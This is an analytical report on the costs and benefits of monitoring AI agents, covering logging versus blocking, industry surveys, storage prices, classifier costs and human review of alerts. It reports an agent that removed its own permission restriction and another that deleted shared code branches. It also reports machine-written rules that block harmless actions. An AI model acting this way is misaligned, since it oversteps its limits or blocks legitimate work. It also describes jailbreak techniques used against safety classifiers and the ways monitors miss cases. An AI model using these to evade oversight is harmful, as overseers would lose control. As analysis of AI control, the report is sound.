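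Records are also useful in everyday work. Engineers use them to find out why an agent gave a poor answer, and managers use them to see which agent is driving up the computing bill. Blocking a payment also saves money, but the saving is hard to see because nobody can be sure what the payment would have cost. So a manager defending next year's budget will find it easier to point to faults that engineers fixed using traces.

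Companies prefer recording agents' actions to blocking them mainly because recording never turns away a customer. When a rule wrongly blocks a refund or an order, somebody complains and the team that wrote the rule gets the blame, but a log is only expected to record a wrong payment, not stop it. Companies also have less reason to block actions that harm others, and some of the most useful blocks, such as one on messages containing another person's address, mainly protect customers.

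Sellers offer products that match these preferences. The product comparison by Telukunta and colleagues suggests that a company buying a typical observability platform may get excellent traces but no way to stop a payment.

It can still be right to record agents' actions before restricting them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test rules in log-only mode before enforcing them, to avoid disrupting live traffic. AWS says the results appear in traces, so the retailer can count how many legitimate refunds a new rule would have blocked. A company that spends heavily on records this year may be preparing to enforce next year. The view describes a mistake only if the company leaves the rule in log-only mode after the test.

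### What rules miss and what blocking costs

A rule, like a limit by design, stops only what its author foresaw, even when the author is an AI. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules from examples, and the rules caught 87.26% of risky code. Some of the rest got through because a rule protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones. The retailer will usually learn about a new kind of failure from its records, and it can't write a rule for that failure until then.

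Rules can also block safe actions. Given a vague instruction to avoid unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned the household robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant. Even the handwritten rules reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot agent completed, from 58.62% to 54.26%. For the coding agent, the rules flagged 333 programs in a test where every instruction was risky, and the researchers judged 58 of those programs harmless. In ordinary work, where most instructions are harmless, false positives could make up a much larger share of the flags.

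Small errors in a policy also matter. Amazon's sample policy for a refund tool is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the published rule permits only amounts below $500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500.

Whether to block depends on how often the checker is right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of flagged actions that really are wrong, H the loss from letting a wrong one through, and B the cost of blocking a good one. Blocking every flagged action is worthwhile when

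pH > (1 − p)B.

The retailer's second model flags 444 refunds a month, of which 150 are wrong, so p is about 34%. With H at €60, blocking them saves money only if a wrongful refusal costs less than about €31. If each wrongful refusal costs €40 in complaints and lost business, the retailer saves €9,000 by blocking the wrong refunds but loses €11,760 by refusing 294 honest customers.

Holding the refunds for a reviewer is much cheaper. If a short delay costs €3 per honest customer, or €882 in all, the retailer is €5,118 ahead after also paying €3,000 for computing and reviewers' time. This assumes that the reviewers stop every wrong refund that reaches them. If they approve half of them, which is quite possible given how people treated the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, the gain falls to €618.

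### Actions worth stopping

The formula favours enforcement when H is large compared with B. If the refunds averaged €3,000, the retailer could justify blocking them as long as each wrongful refusal cost it no more than about €1,530. The obvious candidates for enforcement are irreversible actions, such as large payments, deletions of important data and messages that disclose confidential information. According to VentureBeat, FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, recommends a human checkpoint before an agent acts or makes a transaction.

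Enforcement is also worthwhile when an action almost never has a legitimate purpose, since B is then close to zero. VentureBeat recounts a case that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described at a conference. An agent trying to fix a problem lacked the permission it needed, so it removed the restriction, and every identity check passed. Few companies would lose anything by preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

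A precise rule raises p. The retailer can compare any address in an outgoing message with the address on the customer's account and block the message if they differ. That would stop the most obvious leaks and would probably cost far less than the €6,000 a month for a second model to read every message. A customer sending a gift would trigger a false positive, so the rule would need an exception for delivery addresses on the customer's own orders.

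Records are usually enough when an agent looks up an order or drafts a reply that an employee will read. VentureBeat concedes this for an agent that only summarises documents and has no tools. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of companies already let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and require human review for riskier ones. Refunds of €60 or €180 are harder to handle, because there are too many for a person to approve each one and they vary too much for a fixed rule. The retailer's best option is probably to have the second model read each refund before payment and an employee decide only the ones it flags.

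## How much is monitored and spent, and how far the surveys can be trusted

Surveys give very different figures for how many companies monitor their agents. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 94% of respondents with agents in production have some form of observability. Dimensional Research's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025), a survey of IT managers for the software company Elastic, found that only 8% of companies had fully set up observability for the generative AI applications they build themselves. Both figures may be accurate, since the surveys covered different groups and measured different things.

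Most of the other large surveys also come from companies with something to sell. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) presents the latest survey by New Relic, a monitoring company. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* presents one by its subsidiary Splunk. Monte Carlo (2026) and Gravitee (2026) also ran surveys, and both sell tools to companies that run agents. Two consultancies, Deloitte and Avanade, asked about governance more broadly.

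| Sponsor | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, from Dimensional Research | 2025 | 526 managers who choose or buy observability tools | Observability for in-house generative AI applications | 8% finished, 36% in progress, 41% planning |
| LangChain | November–December 2025 | 1,340 volunteers, 63% of them in technology | Observability and evaluation of agents | 89% have some observability, 52% run offline evaluations, 37% run online ones |
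| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 senior technology staff in the US and UK | Share of the company's agents that it monitors and secures | About half |
| Deloitte | Published January 2026 | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries | Mature governance for agents | 21% have it |
| Monte Carlo | Early 2026 | 165 engineers and 95 leaders | Tracing a failure from end to end | 47% of engineers find it easy |
| New Relic, from Young and Under30CEO | Published September 2026 | 2,575 IT and engineering staff | Monitoring of agentic systems | 44% do it, 77% expect to within a year |
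| Splunk, from Cisco | Published October 2026 | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Importance of monitoring AI | 87% call it a priority |
| Avanade, from Help Net Security | Published November 2026 | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Need for a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% see one |

### What counts as monitored

LangChain's survey asked about several levels of monitoring, and its results show how much the definition matters. Of the respondents with agents in production, 94% had some observability, 71.5% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, and 44.8% ran online evaluations, which score the agent's live work. A company that keeps only basic logs could be among the 94%. Monitoring means checking records as well as keeping them, so 44.8% is probably closer to the true share of companies that monitor their agents, though it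 may leave out those that check live runs with simple rules.

Elastic's 8% is low because it counts only companies that had finished installing monitoring. Another 36% had started, which brings the total to 44%. That is close to the 47% of organisations that monitored their AI applications in New Relic's 2026 survey, according to Under30CEO. The two surveys roughly agree if New Relic's respondents counted a half-finished installation as monitoring. Neither figure is specific to agents, because an AI application can be a simple chatbot.

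Elastic's survey also found that 85% of companies expected to use observability on their generative AI, and that 85% already used generative AI to help with observability. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the second is about AI helping engineers find faults in ordinary software, which doesn't require anyone to monitor the AI.

A stricter definition gives a lower figure. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium in which 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs, and only 17% monitored what agents sent to one another. Deloitte's 21% is for mature governance, and its examples of that include both monitoring and clear limits on which decisions an agent can make alone. A company that watched its agents closely but never wrote those limits down might therefore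 not be counted in the 21%.

New Relic's 44% is a share of all organisations surveyed, including some with no agents to monitor. Young reports that a quarter of organisations had put agents into production with no monitoring. If those organisations are separate from the 44%, about 69% had agents, and nearly two-thirds of that group monitored them. The share without monitoring would still be large, but smaller than the 56% a reader might infer from the headline figure.

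### Companies and agents

Most surveys count companies, while Gravitee asked what share of its agents each company monitored. Suppose one company has 10 agents and monitors nine, and another has 90 agents and also monitors nine. Only 18 of the 100 agents are monitored, but a survey that counts companies would report 100%, because both companies monitor some agents. Averaging the two companies' percentages (90% and 10%) would give 50%.

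Gravitee's figure is an average in which a company with three agents counts as much as one with 300, but Gravitee still used it to estimate the number of unmonitored agents in the US and UK. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains the calculation. Respondents' companies had an average of 36.9 agents, and according to government figures, the US has 77,000 businesses with at least 250 employees and the UK has 8,250. Multiplying that average by the total number of businesses gives about 3.1 million agents, of which Gravitee considered roughly half unmonitored.

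This assumes that the companies surveyed had as many agents as other large companies, and that companies with many agents monitor the same share of them as companies with few. Either assumption could be wrong. Technology executives at companies without agents had less reason to take part in the survey, which would make the total too high.

Companies also don't know how many agents they have. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they had not known about. If a manager knows of 40 agents and the company monitors 20 of them, the manager will truthfully report that half are monitored, but if employees have set up another 20 without telling anyone, the real share is a third. Government has the same problem with AI in general. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office in which only five of 20 federal agencies had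 comprehensive data on each of their uses of AI.

### Who answered

LangChain makes tools for building agents, and people chose whether to answer its public survey, so respondents probably knew more about observability than most people who run agents. Almost half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, where the person answering may have installed the observability tools personally. Technology companies made up 63% of the sample, and consumer goods and manufacturing companies 3% each, so it probably included few retailers.

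Leaders also tend to give more favorable answers than engineers. In Monte Carlo's survey, 62% of leaders said their agents had automated rollbacks or kill switches, compared with 52% of the engineers who build and run them. Leaders were also more likely to report reviews after incidents (69% to 62%) and formal reliability targets (62% to 54%). With samples this small, a difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so no single comparison is convincing, but leaders gave the more favorable answer in all three. Of the most senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, yet half of those leaders had discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know it could reach.

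That should lower confidence in the surveys answered only by managers, which include Elastic's and Avanade's. But engineers' answers can be inconsistent too. In Splunk's survey, 58% said their organisation could effectively monitor for hallucinations (statements the AI makes up), according to Infosecurity Magazine, while 56% said they couldn't measure things like the quality of a model's responses. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% gave both answers. An organisation could detect invented facts without being able to score a whole reply, but some respondents were probably guessing.

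Respondents can interpret a word like "monitored" loosely, so questions about specific events or tasks leave less room for optimism. Monte Carlo found that 52% of engineers learned of problems from customers' complaints and that 36% couldn't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite another survey in which half of the organisations couldn't produce a complete record of who had used their AI within one business day.

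### The 47% figure

The best-known number about unmonitored agents comes from Gravitee's survey, but sources disagree about what it measures. According to Gravitee's press release, 47% of agents are "not actively monitored and not secured", and IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) repeated this. CSO Online, reporting on the same survey, wrote that the average share not actively monitored and secured was 53%, which would make 47% the share that is monitored and secured.

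Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi first write that companies actively monitor only 47.1% of deployed agents, then write in the same paper that 47.1% of agents lack active monitoring. They credit the first claim to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, although the number matches Gravitee's.

Most likely, Gravitee's respondents reported monitoring 47% of their agents and the press release reversed the meaning. If companies monitored 47.1% of their agents, they left 52.9% unmonitored, which rounds to CSO Online's 53%. Both statements could be true if 47% of agents had neither monitoring nor security and 53% lacked at least one, but it would be a surprising coincidence for the two figures to add up to exactly 100.

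Gravitee's estimate of the number of agents doesn't show which of the two readings is right. If 47% of the 3.1 million agents are unmonitored, the total is just under 1.5 million; if 53% are, it is about 1.6 million. The press release uses both "an estimated 1.5 million" and "more than 1.5 million".

None of these accounts quotes the survey question. The missing wording matters more than the difference between 47% and 53%, because the question apparently combined monitoring with security. An agent with complete traces but overly broad permissions might count as failing. The survey supports the rough claim that senior technology staff thought their companies properly monitored and secured about half of their agents. It can't support a comparison with New Relic's 44% or LangChain's 44.8%, even though the numbers are close.

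The surveys are easy to confuse because three of them report the figure 47% for different things. In New Relic's survey, 47% of organisations monitored AI applications, and in Monte Carlo's, 47% of engineers could easily trace failures. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent, and 53% had seen agents exceed their permissions. Sample sizes also get mixed up. Gravitee surveyed 750 people, but the news site Claw Times gives the number as 919, which is also the size of a separate survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace.

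### What sponsors gain

A company that sells monitoring products benefits when customers think they have too little monitoring. Gravitee, Cisco, Monte Carlo and Young all conclude that organisations are adopting AI faster than they can monitor or support it, and each recommends the kind of product its sponsor sells. Gravitee's chief executive, Rory Blundell, told CSO Online that the survey began with the hypothesis that businesses had not caught up with governing agents, and said the research "validates that".

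The sponsor can make a gap look large without inventing anything, by choosing a demanding definition or describing the answers more dramatically than respondents did. In a mild example, the report on Elastic's survey says that 67% of companies "regularly" face unexpected observability costs, but 56% had chosen "occasionally" and only 11% "frequently". Elastic itself later wrote that 94% of organisations were implementing or planning observability for their AI applications, but the survey figure was 85%. Another 9% had such applications but no plans to monitor them, so Elastic may have reached 94% by including them.

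Reporting a small gap can also help sellers. LangChain calls observability "table stakes", meaning a minimum that everyone needs, which may make a company without it feel it has fallen behind. LangChain also sells evaluation tools, and its survey found much more room for growth in evaluation. Its 94% figure is therefore weaker evidence against the sellers' usual claim of a large gap than it first appears.

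Some findings are more credible because they make the sponsor's product look less necessary or less attractive. Monte Carlo reports that 22% of respondents expected to rebuild their agent systems substantially when engineers and leaders shared responsibility for failures, compared with 70% when engineers alone were responsible. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company could reduce its problems by reorganising instead of buying software. Splunk's respondents complained about the price of observability, and Elastic's wanted to spend less on it. But both sponsors can use these findings to advertise cheaper products, so the results aren't wholly against their interest.

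Deloitte and Avanade don't mainly sell monitoring software, but consultancies also profit when clients feel unprepared. The bias should affect the overall figures more than comparisons between groups. If Monte Carlo's wording made everyone sound worse, it would have affected leaders and engineers alike, and the difference between them would still be informative.

### Whether companies carry out their plans

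New Relic's forecast that 77% of organisations will monitor their agents by 2027 is central to the view that spending is catching up. The forecast can't be checked directly yet, but New Relic's earlier surveys give some idea of how quickly coverage grows. The *Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025) found that the share of organisations using AI monitoring rose 12 percentage points, from 42% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. At that pace, the forecast rise from 44% to 77% in a year, an increase of 33 points, would take almost three years.

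The figure for AI applications fell from 54% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Samples of this size would rarely produce a seven-point drop by chance. The most likely cause is a change in the question, because the 2025 report discusses its figure in a chapter on observability *powered* by AI, and some respondents that year may have meant monitoring done by AI. The 2026 survey also had about 900 more respondents. The drop is therefore not proof that companies cut back, but there is no evidence of progress in 2026 either.

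Companies did not carry out another plan from the same survey. In 2025, 52% of organisations planned to combine their monitoring tools into a single platform, and the average number of tools per organisation had fallen to 4.4. In 2026 it rose to about five. Young attributes the increase to specialised AI tools, so companies may have abandoned the plan partly because they were buying tools to monitor AI. That would be good for coverage, but it is still a reason to distrust stated plans.

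OpenTelemetry, the shared format for traces, provides a second test. In Elastic's previous survey, 6% of companies used it in production, 31% were experimenting with it and 39% were evaluating it. A year later, 11% used it in production. If every company that was experimenting had gone ahead, the figure would have been 37%. The 77% of companies that Elastic found were setting up observability for AI applications or planning to will probably also take longer than they expect.

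Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that, of the six AI controls IBM's annual study of data breaches measured in both 2025 and 2026, five became less common. The share of organisations that required the IT department to approve AI tools before deployment fell from 45% to 38%. The sample changed each year and included only organisations that had suffered breaches, so the declines may partly reflect who was in it, but they are hard to reconcile with steady improvement.

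In another Monte Carlo survey, 73% of enterprises said they would not release an agent without monitoring and alerts, which leaves 27% that made no such commitment. This is consistent with New Relic's finding that a quarter of organisations had unmonitored agents in production. It doesn't show that the 73% kept their word, because different people answered the two surveys, and Monte Carlo also found that 64% of organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared.

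### What companies spend

There is much less evidence on spending than on coverage. The survey questions were mostly about whether budgets were rising or falling, and almost never about how much money went to monitoring agents.

Elastic's survey is the most useful because its respondents choose or approve purchases. Only 17% of their organisations treated observability as a growth area that required new investment. Another 70% wanted more value from what they already spent, and 13% saw a chance to cut costs. At 54% of organisations, leaders were demanding more justification for the expense. Almost all (96%) were taking steps to reduce it, with 42% limiting observability to critical systems and 31% recording only samples of their data.

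These budgets cover all of a company's software. In a Dynatrace survey of 919 leaders responsible for agents, 74% expected their agent budgets to increase in the next year. Together, the surveys suggest that many companies are spending more on agents while trying to hold down overall observability costs.

These survey results don't prove that monitoring of agents is falling behind. Suppose a company spends €1,000,000 a year on observability, of which €20,000 goes to its agents. It could triple the agents' share to €60,000 by cutting the rest of the observability budget by about 4%. Its manager would still correctly tell Elastic's researchers that the total observability budget wasn't growing.

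Avanade's survey points to higher spending. The most common area of heavy AI investment, reported by 47% of respondents, combined security, privacy, governance and regulatory compliance. But this category is so broad that a company could qualify by hiring privacy lawyers, and it is unclear what respondents considered heavy. The same survey found that 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% of larger ones. Large companies can spread the fixed cost of monitoring over more agents, which may explain part of the difference.

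Sellers' revenue is another clue to how much companies spend. Honeycomb (2026), an observability company, announced in November that its recurring revenue had grown by more than 70% in a year. That contrasts with the 17% of companies in Elastic's survey that planned new investment, although one seller can grow quickly by taking customers from others. Honeycomb also said that over 70% of its customers used Canvas or its MCP service every week. Both let AI investigate data about a company's software, so some of the growth probably came from customers who wanted AI to do the monitoring but had no agents of their own to monitor.

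AI agent risks reportedly receive 6% of security budgets. The figure seems to come from a 2026 report by Arkose Labs, a security company, and people usually repeat it without explaining what counts as such spending. Even if it's accurate, it's hard to interpret without knowing how much a company relies on agents. Spending 6% may be generous if agents make up 1% of the company's systems, but careless if they handle half of its payments. The figure also excludes some of what companies spend on monitoring agents. The retailer's second model might be in the customer-service budget, and the person who reviews flagged refunds might be in the wage bill.

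In almost the opposite complaint, 57% of Splunk's respondents said that observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored (Dubie, 2026, *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*). Engineers may not see all of a company's bills, so the true share could be quite different. The answer also concerns ordinary computer systems, and 55% of respondents said they couldn't accurately control their AI costs. Still, companies can already be spending a lot on records when they add their first agent, which may make them reluctant to buy more.

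### Why a low ratio is not enough

The right amount of monitoring depends on the losses it can prevent, which have little to do with the price of the agents. Critics often compare what companies spend on controlling AI with what they spend on AI itself, but a low ratio doesn't by itself show that companies spend too little on monitoring.

Gordon and Loeb's formula shows this. Suppose two companies each spend €1,000,000 a year on agents, and monitoring works as well as in the earlier example, where the first €100,000 halves the chance of failure. The first company's agents summarise documents, and without extra monitoring their mistakes would cost it an expected €80,000 a year. The second company's agents pay suppliers, and the expected loss is €2,000,000.

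| | Document agents | Payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on agents | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Expected loss without extra monitoring | €80,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Actual extra monitoring | €20,000 | €200,000 |
| Monitoring as a share of agent spending | 2% | 20% |
| Best amount of extra monitoring | €0 | about €347,000 |

The company with the 2% ratio spends too much, since its €20,000 prevents only about €13,000 of losses. The company with the 20% ratio spends too little, since another €147,000 would reduce its expected losses by about €219,000. An industry average of the two would be 11%, which wouldn't show whether either company spends the right amount. If the agents could also harm outsiders, the best amount for society would be higher for both companies, and how much higher would depend on what harm the agents could do.

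A ratio can also fall because monitoring has improved. When Anthropic made its misuse classifiers much cheaper to run, anyone looking only at the ratio would have thought the company had nearly abandoned them. Building limits into an agent's design, such as by removing a refund tool, also keeps the ratio low because it costs so little.

The figure for spending on agents is also a problem because it may include experiments that never reach a customer, or consultants' fees for redesigning a department, neither of which needs live monitoring. If a company spends more on experiments and keeps the same 10 agents in production, its ratio of monitoring spending to agent spending falls, even though those agents are as well monitored as before.

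Ratios are more informative when they compare similar agents. If two retailers run refund agents with the same powers and one spends a tenth as much on checking them, there is good reason to ask why. A ratio of zero also deserves attention when an agent can move money or reveal customers' data. New Relic found unmonitored agents at a quarter of organisations, and some of those agents may have had such powers, but the published results don't cover what they could do.

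## What monitoring costs and whether it is getting cheaper

To monitor an agent properly, a company has to store the agent's records, run automatic checks on them and pay people to review the alerts. It also needs engineers to build and maintain the system, and its users may have to wait while a check runs. Srikumar and Nguyen think companies choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets instead of risk. They compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors instead of how ill the patients are.

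In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank's agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. The alerts need reviewers expert enough to tell whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor an agent that runs compliance checks on loans much more heavily than one that summarises meetings.

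The price of monitoring matters, but only relative to the losses it prevents. Suppose a check on the meeting agent costs €200 a month and prevents €50 of losses, while a check on the loan agent costs €2,000 a month and prevents €10,000. A manager who looks only at price would buy the first check and lose the bank €150 a month, when the second would have saved it €8,000. But if the second check cost €12,000 a month, the bank would be right to decline it, however risky the loans.

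Srikumar and Nguyen give no figures for how many companies' budgets determine their monitoring. A tight budget can also lead a company to rank its systems by importance. For example, some organisations in Elastic's survey saved money by limiting observability to critical systems, although "critical" may only mean that the business can't run without them.

### Storing the records

Basic storage is cheap at published prices. Langfuse counts every trace, every recorded step and every score as one unit, as Langfuse's *Billable Units* explains. The €180 headphones refund would use nine units: one for the trace, four for model calls, three for tool calls and one for a score from a second model. Langfuse's *Pricing* includes 100,000 units a month and charges $8 for each further 100,000, or less at high volume. If all 100,000 of the retailer's monthly conversations were as long as this one, they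 would use 900,000 units, and the monthly bill would be

$29 + (8 × $8) = $93.

The $29 plan keeps records available for 90 days. A plan with three years of access costs $199, which would bring the bill to $263. Toolradar's *Langfuse Pricing 2026* (2026) confirmed both fees on 17 November. It also lists a free plan with 50,000 units a month, enough for a small shop with 5,000 such conversations.

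Arize's *AI observability pricing* explains that other sellers measure usage differently. LangChain's product LangSmith charges by the trace, so a run with 500 steps can cost the same as a run with five. In June 2026 it charged $2.50 per 1,000 traces kept for 14 days, according to *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* (2026). LangChain's *Pricing* lists $39 per user, including 10,000 traces, so the retailer would have paid $264 with one user. The monitoring company Datadog charges at least $160 a month for 100,000 records of model calls, which the retailer would use up after 25,000 conversations.

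Monitoring prices can differ greatly between sellers. OpenObserve (2026) calculated that monitoring the same 500,000 requests a month would cost about $241 on Langfuse, $2,567 on LangSmith and $6 on its own product. OpenObserve chose the example, and it charges by the amount of data, so the gap would be narrower for an agent that stores long documents in its traces. A deployer has to work out the bill for its own agents before it can tell which seller is cheapest.

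Even a large deployer could probably afford the storage. If a bank's agents took a million actions a day and each action produced two records, they would produce 60 million records in a 30-day month. Langfuse would charge at most about $5,000 for that month's records, with three years of access. Srikumar and Nguyen's claim that logging everything becomes impractical therefore looks too strong for a bank of this size, unless its agents produce far more records per action.

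Storage shows no clear sign of getting cheaper. An older page, LangChain's *Data Retention*, lists 14-day storage at $0.50 per 1,000 traces, a fifth of the June 2026 price. Small charges can also add up across a company's other software. Over half of the respondents to Splunk's survey said observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored.

### Privacy

The retailer's traces contain names, addresses and complaints, so keeping them creates a risk for its customers. LangChain notes that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

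Keeping records longer can add more in expected losses from theft than in storage costs. The retailer holds about 300,000 conversations if it keeps records for 90 days, and eventually 3.6 million if it keeps them for three years. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone steals them, and each stolen conversation causes €1 of harm. The expected loss is €1,500 a year with the shorter period and €18,000 with the longer one, while the longer period adds only about $2,000 a year to the storage bill. Much of the loss would fall on customers, so a retailer that considers only its storage bill may keep too many records.

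Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format to include privacy protections from the start, covering what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. The retailer could keep refund amounts, order numbers and verdicts for three years but delete the text of conversations after 90 days. It could still identify a customer who claims a refund every month, but not why the agent accepted a claim whose conversation had been deleted.

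Some analysis doesn't need the text of messages. For *State of AI Engineering*, a study of how its customers use AI, Datadog estimated message length by counting characters, which let it avoid collecting sensitive data.

### Running a second model

Using a model as capable as the agent's own to check every interaction could double the cost of running the agent, according to Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Most companies would use a smaller model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free-to-download models that classify whether a text complies with a policy the deployer has written. In April 2026, AI Viewer's *OpenAI* page listed the smaller one at $0.075 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model processes).

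The bill depends heavily on how much the monitor reads. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested some monitors that read only the agent's latest message and others that re-read the whole conversation at every message. If a conversation has n messages of m tokens each, the first kind reads mn tokens. The second reads

m(1 + 2 + … + n) = mn(n + 1)/2.

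In a conversation of ten 500-token messages, a monitor that reads each message once processes 5,000 tokens, while one that re-reads the whole conversation after each message processes 27,500. Re-reading all 100,000 of the retailer's conversations would take 2.75 billion tokens a month and cost about $206, excluding the monitor's instructions and answers. The cost of re-reading grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, so a run of 100 messages would need about 2.5 million tokens, 92 times as many as a run of ten.

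Caching can reduce this cost, because the company running the model saves its work on text it has already processed and charges less when the same text comes back. Yet Datadog found that only 28% of calls to models that support caching used any cached text. Checking fewer steps can also reduce the cost. *AgentSoV* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, sets a fixed budget and chooses the steps whose results best distinguish between possible sources of a fault.

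Automatic checks can use a lot of a developer's computing power. OpenAI reported that in some launches, models that reason about safety policies used as much as 16% of its total computing power.

### How Anthropic reduced the cost of its classifiers

The best-documented fall in the cost of checking comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude and block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on example conversations that a model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

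For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to break an early version of their classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across a whole subject. Over an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

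That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical one and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, while the model alone blocked 14%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real requests and added 23.7% to computing costs. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier, stricter version, so they did not test the system with the published cost.

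*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways to get past older classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program, or tell the model to use code words in its answer. A classifier that read the question and answer together was harder to fool but cost 50% more. The researchers then reduced the cost by putting a cheaper check before it.

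| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small model first | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The last system faced about 1,700 hours of attacks, and nobody found a way to get detailed answers to all eight.

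Much of the saving came from ordinary technical progress. A newer model and a more efficient setup cut the main classifier's cost to a third. Putting a small model in front of it then cut the cost by a little under half, and replacing that small model with a probe cut it by a further factor of eight.

The arithmetic of checking in two stages is simple. Suppose the first check costs 0.5% of the agent's own computing and flags 2% of the traffic, and the second check costs 25% but runs only on what the first one flagged. The total added cost is

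0.5% + (2% × 25%) = 1%.

In Anthropic's real system, the first check sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second. Its threshold for flagging can be low because a flag only triggers the second check, so a false positive at this stage rarely bothers a user. But the saving disappears if the first check flags too much. If it flags 20% of traffic, the total in the example rises to 5.5%. Anything the first check misses also never reaches the second.

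The first check takes so little computation because it is a probe, a small formula applied to numbers the model already computes while reading and writing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The retailer can't build such a probe if it uses Claude over the internet, because it has no access to those internal numbers. It would have to run an open model itself or rely on the developer's checks.

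Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of the new system at roughly 1%, but only "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus was an expensive model, and the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper one. For example, a check that costs €1 adds 1% to €100 of computing and 5% to €20. The fall from 23.7% to 1% is real progress, but its size depends partly on which model the classifiers protect.

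To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues at Google used a probe to settle the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has put such probes into its Gemini products, though they did little to stop attackers who kept adjusting their requests.

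### Checking for mistakes instead of misuse

Anthropic's classifiers and Google's probes screen for misuse, so the saving may not carry over to agents' mistakes. A request for help with nerve gas looks suspicious by itself, but a monitor can't tell from a €180 refund alone whether the headphones were broken. An agent that confuses two orders may also show no internal sign of trouble for a probe to detect.

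The nearest test is the automatic check in Claude Code, which caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check mainly targets an agent that misunderstands its task or does more than the user wanted. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting shared copies of the code. The first stage of the check gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about anything the first would block.

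The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%. But the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, while the first check alone missed 6.6%. With so few cases, the 17% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

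Checking in two stages therefore also works for mistakes, but it misses more and costs more. Both stages run on a full language model, which is much more expensive than a probe. Anthropic keeps the cost down by skipping the check for actions such as reading files or editing them inside the user's own project. It hasn't published the cost as a percentage, but it says the check uses few extra tokens. In August 2026, it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team customers for those tokens, and it now pays for the computing itself.

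### Reviewing the alerts

Human review can easily cost more than the rest of monitoring. Suppose 100 of the million actions that the bank's agents take each day are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 10,094 alerts, of which only 95 are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 841 hours, or an eight-hour day for 105 people.

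False positives make up nearly all the work, so catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the workload. A monitor that caught 99% of them would raise only four more alerts. The bank could also reduce false positives by checking only the riskiest actions. Suppose it checks the riskiest 8,000, which include 80 of the 100 harmful actions.

| Actions checked | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts a day | Harmful actions caught | Review time | Reviewers |
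|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,094 | 95 | 841 hours | 105 |
| All 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,095 | 95 | 91 hours | about 11 |
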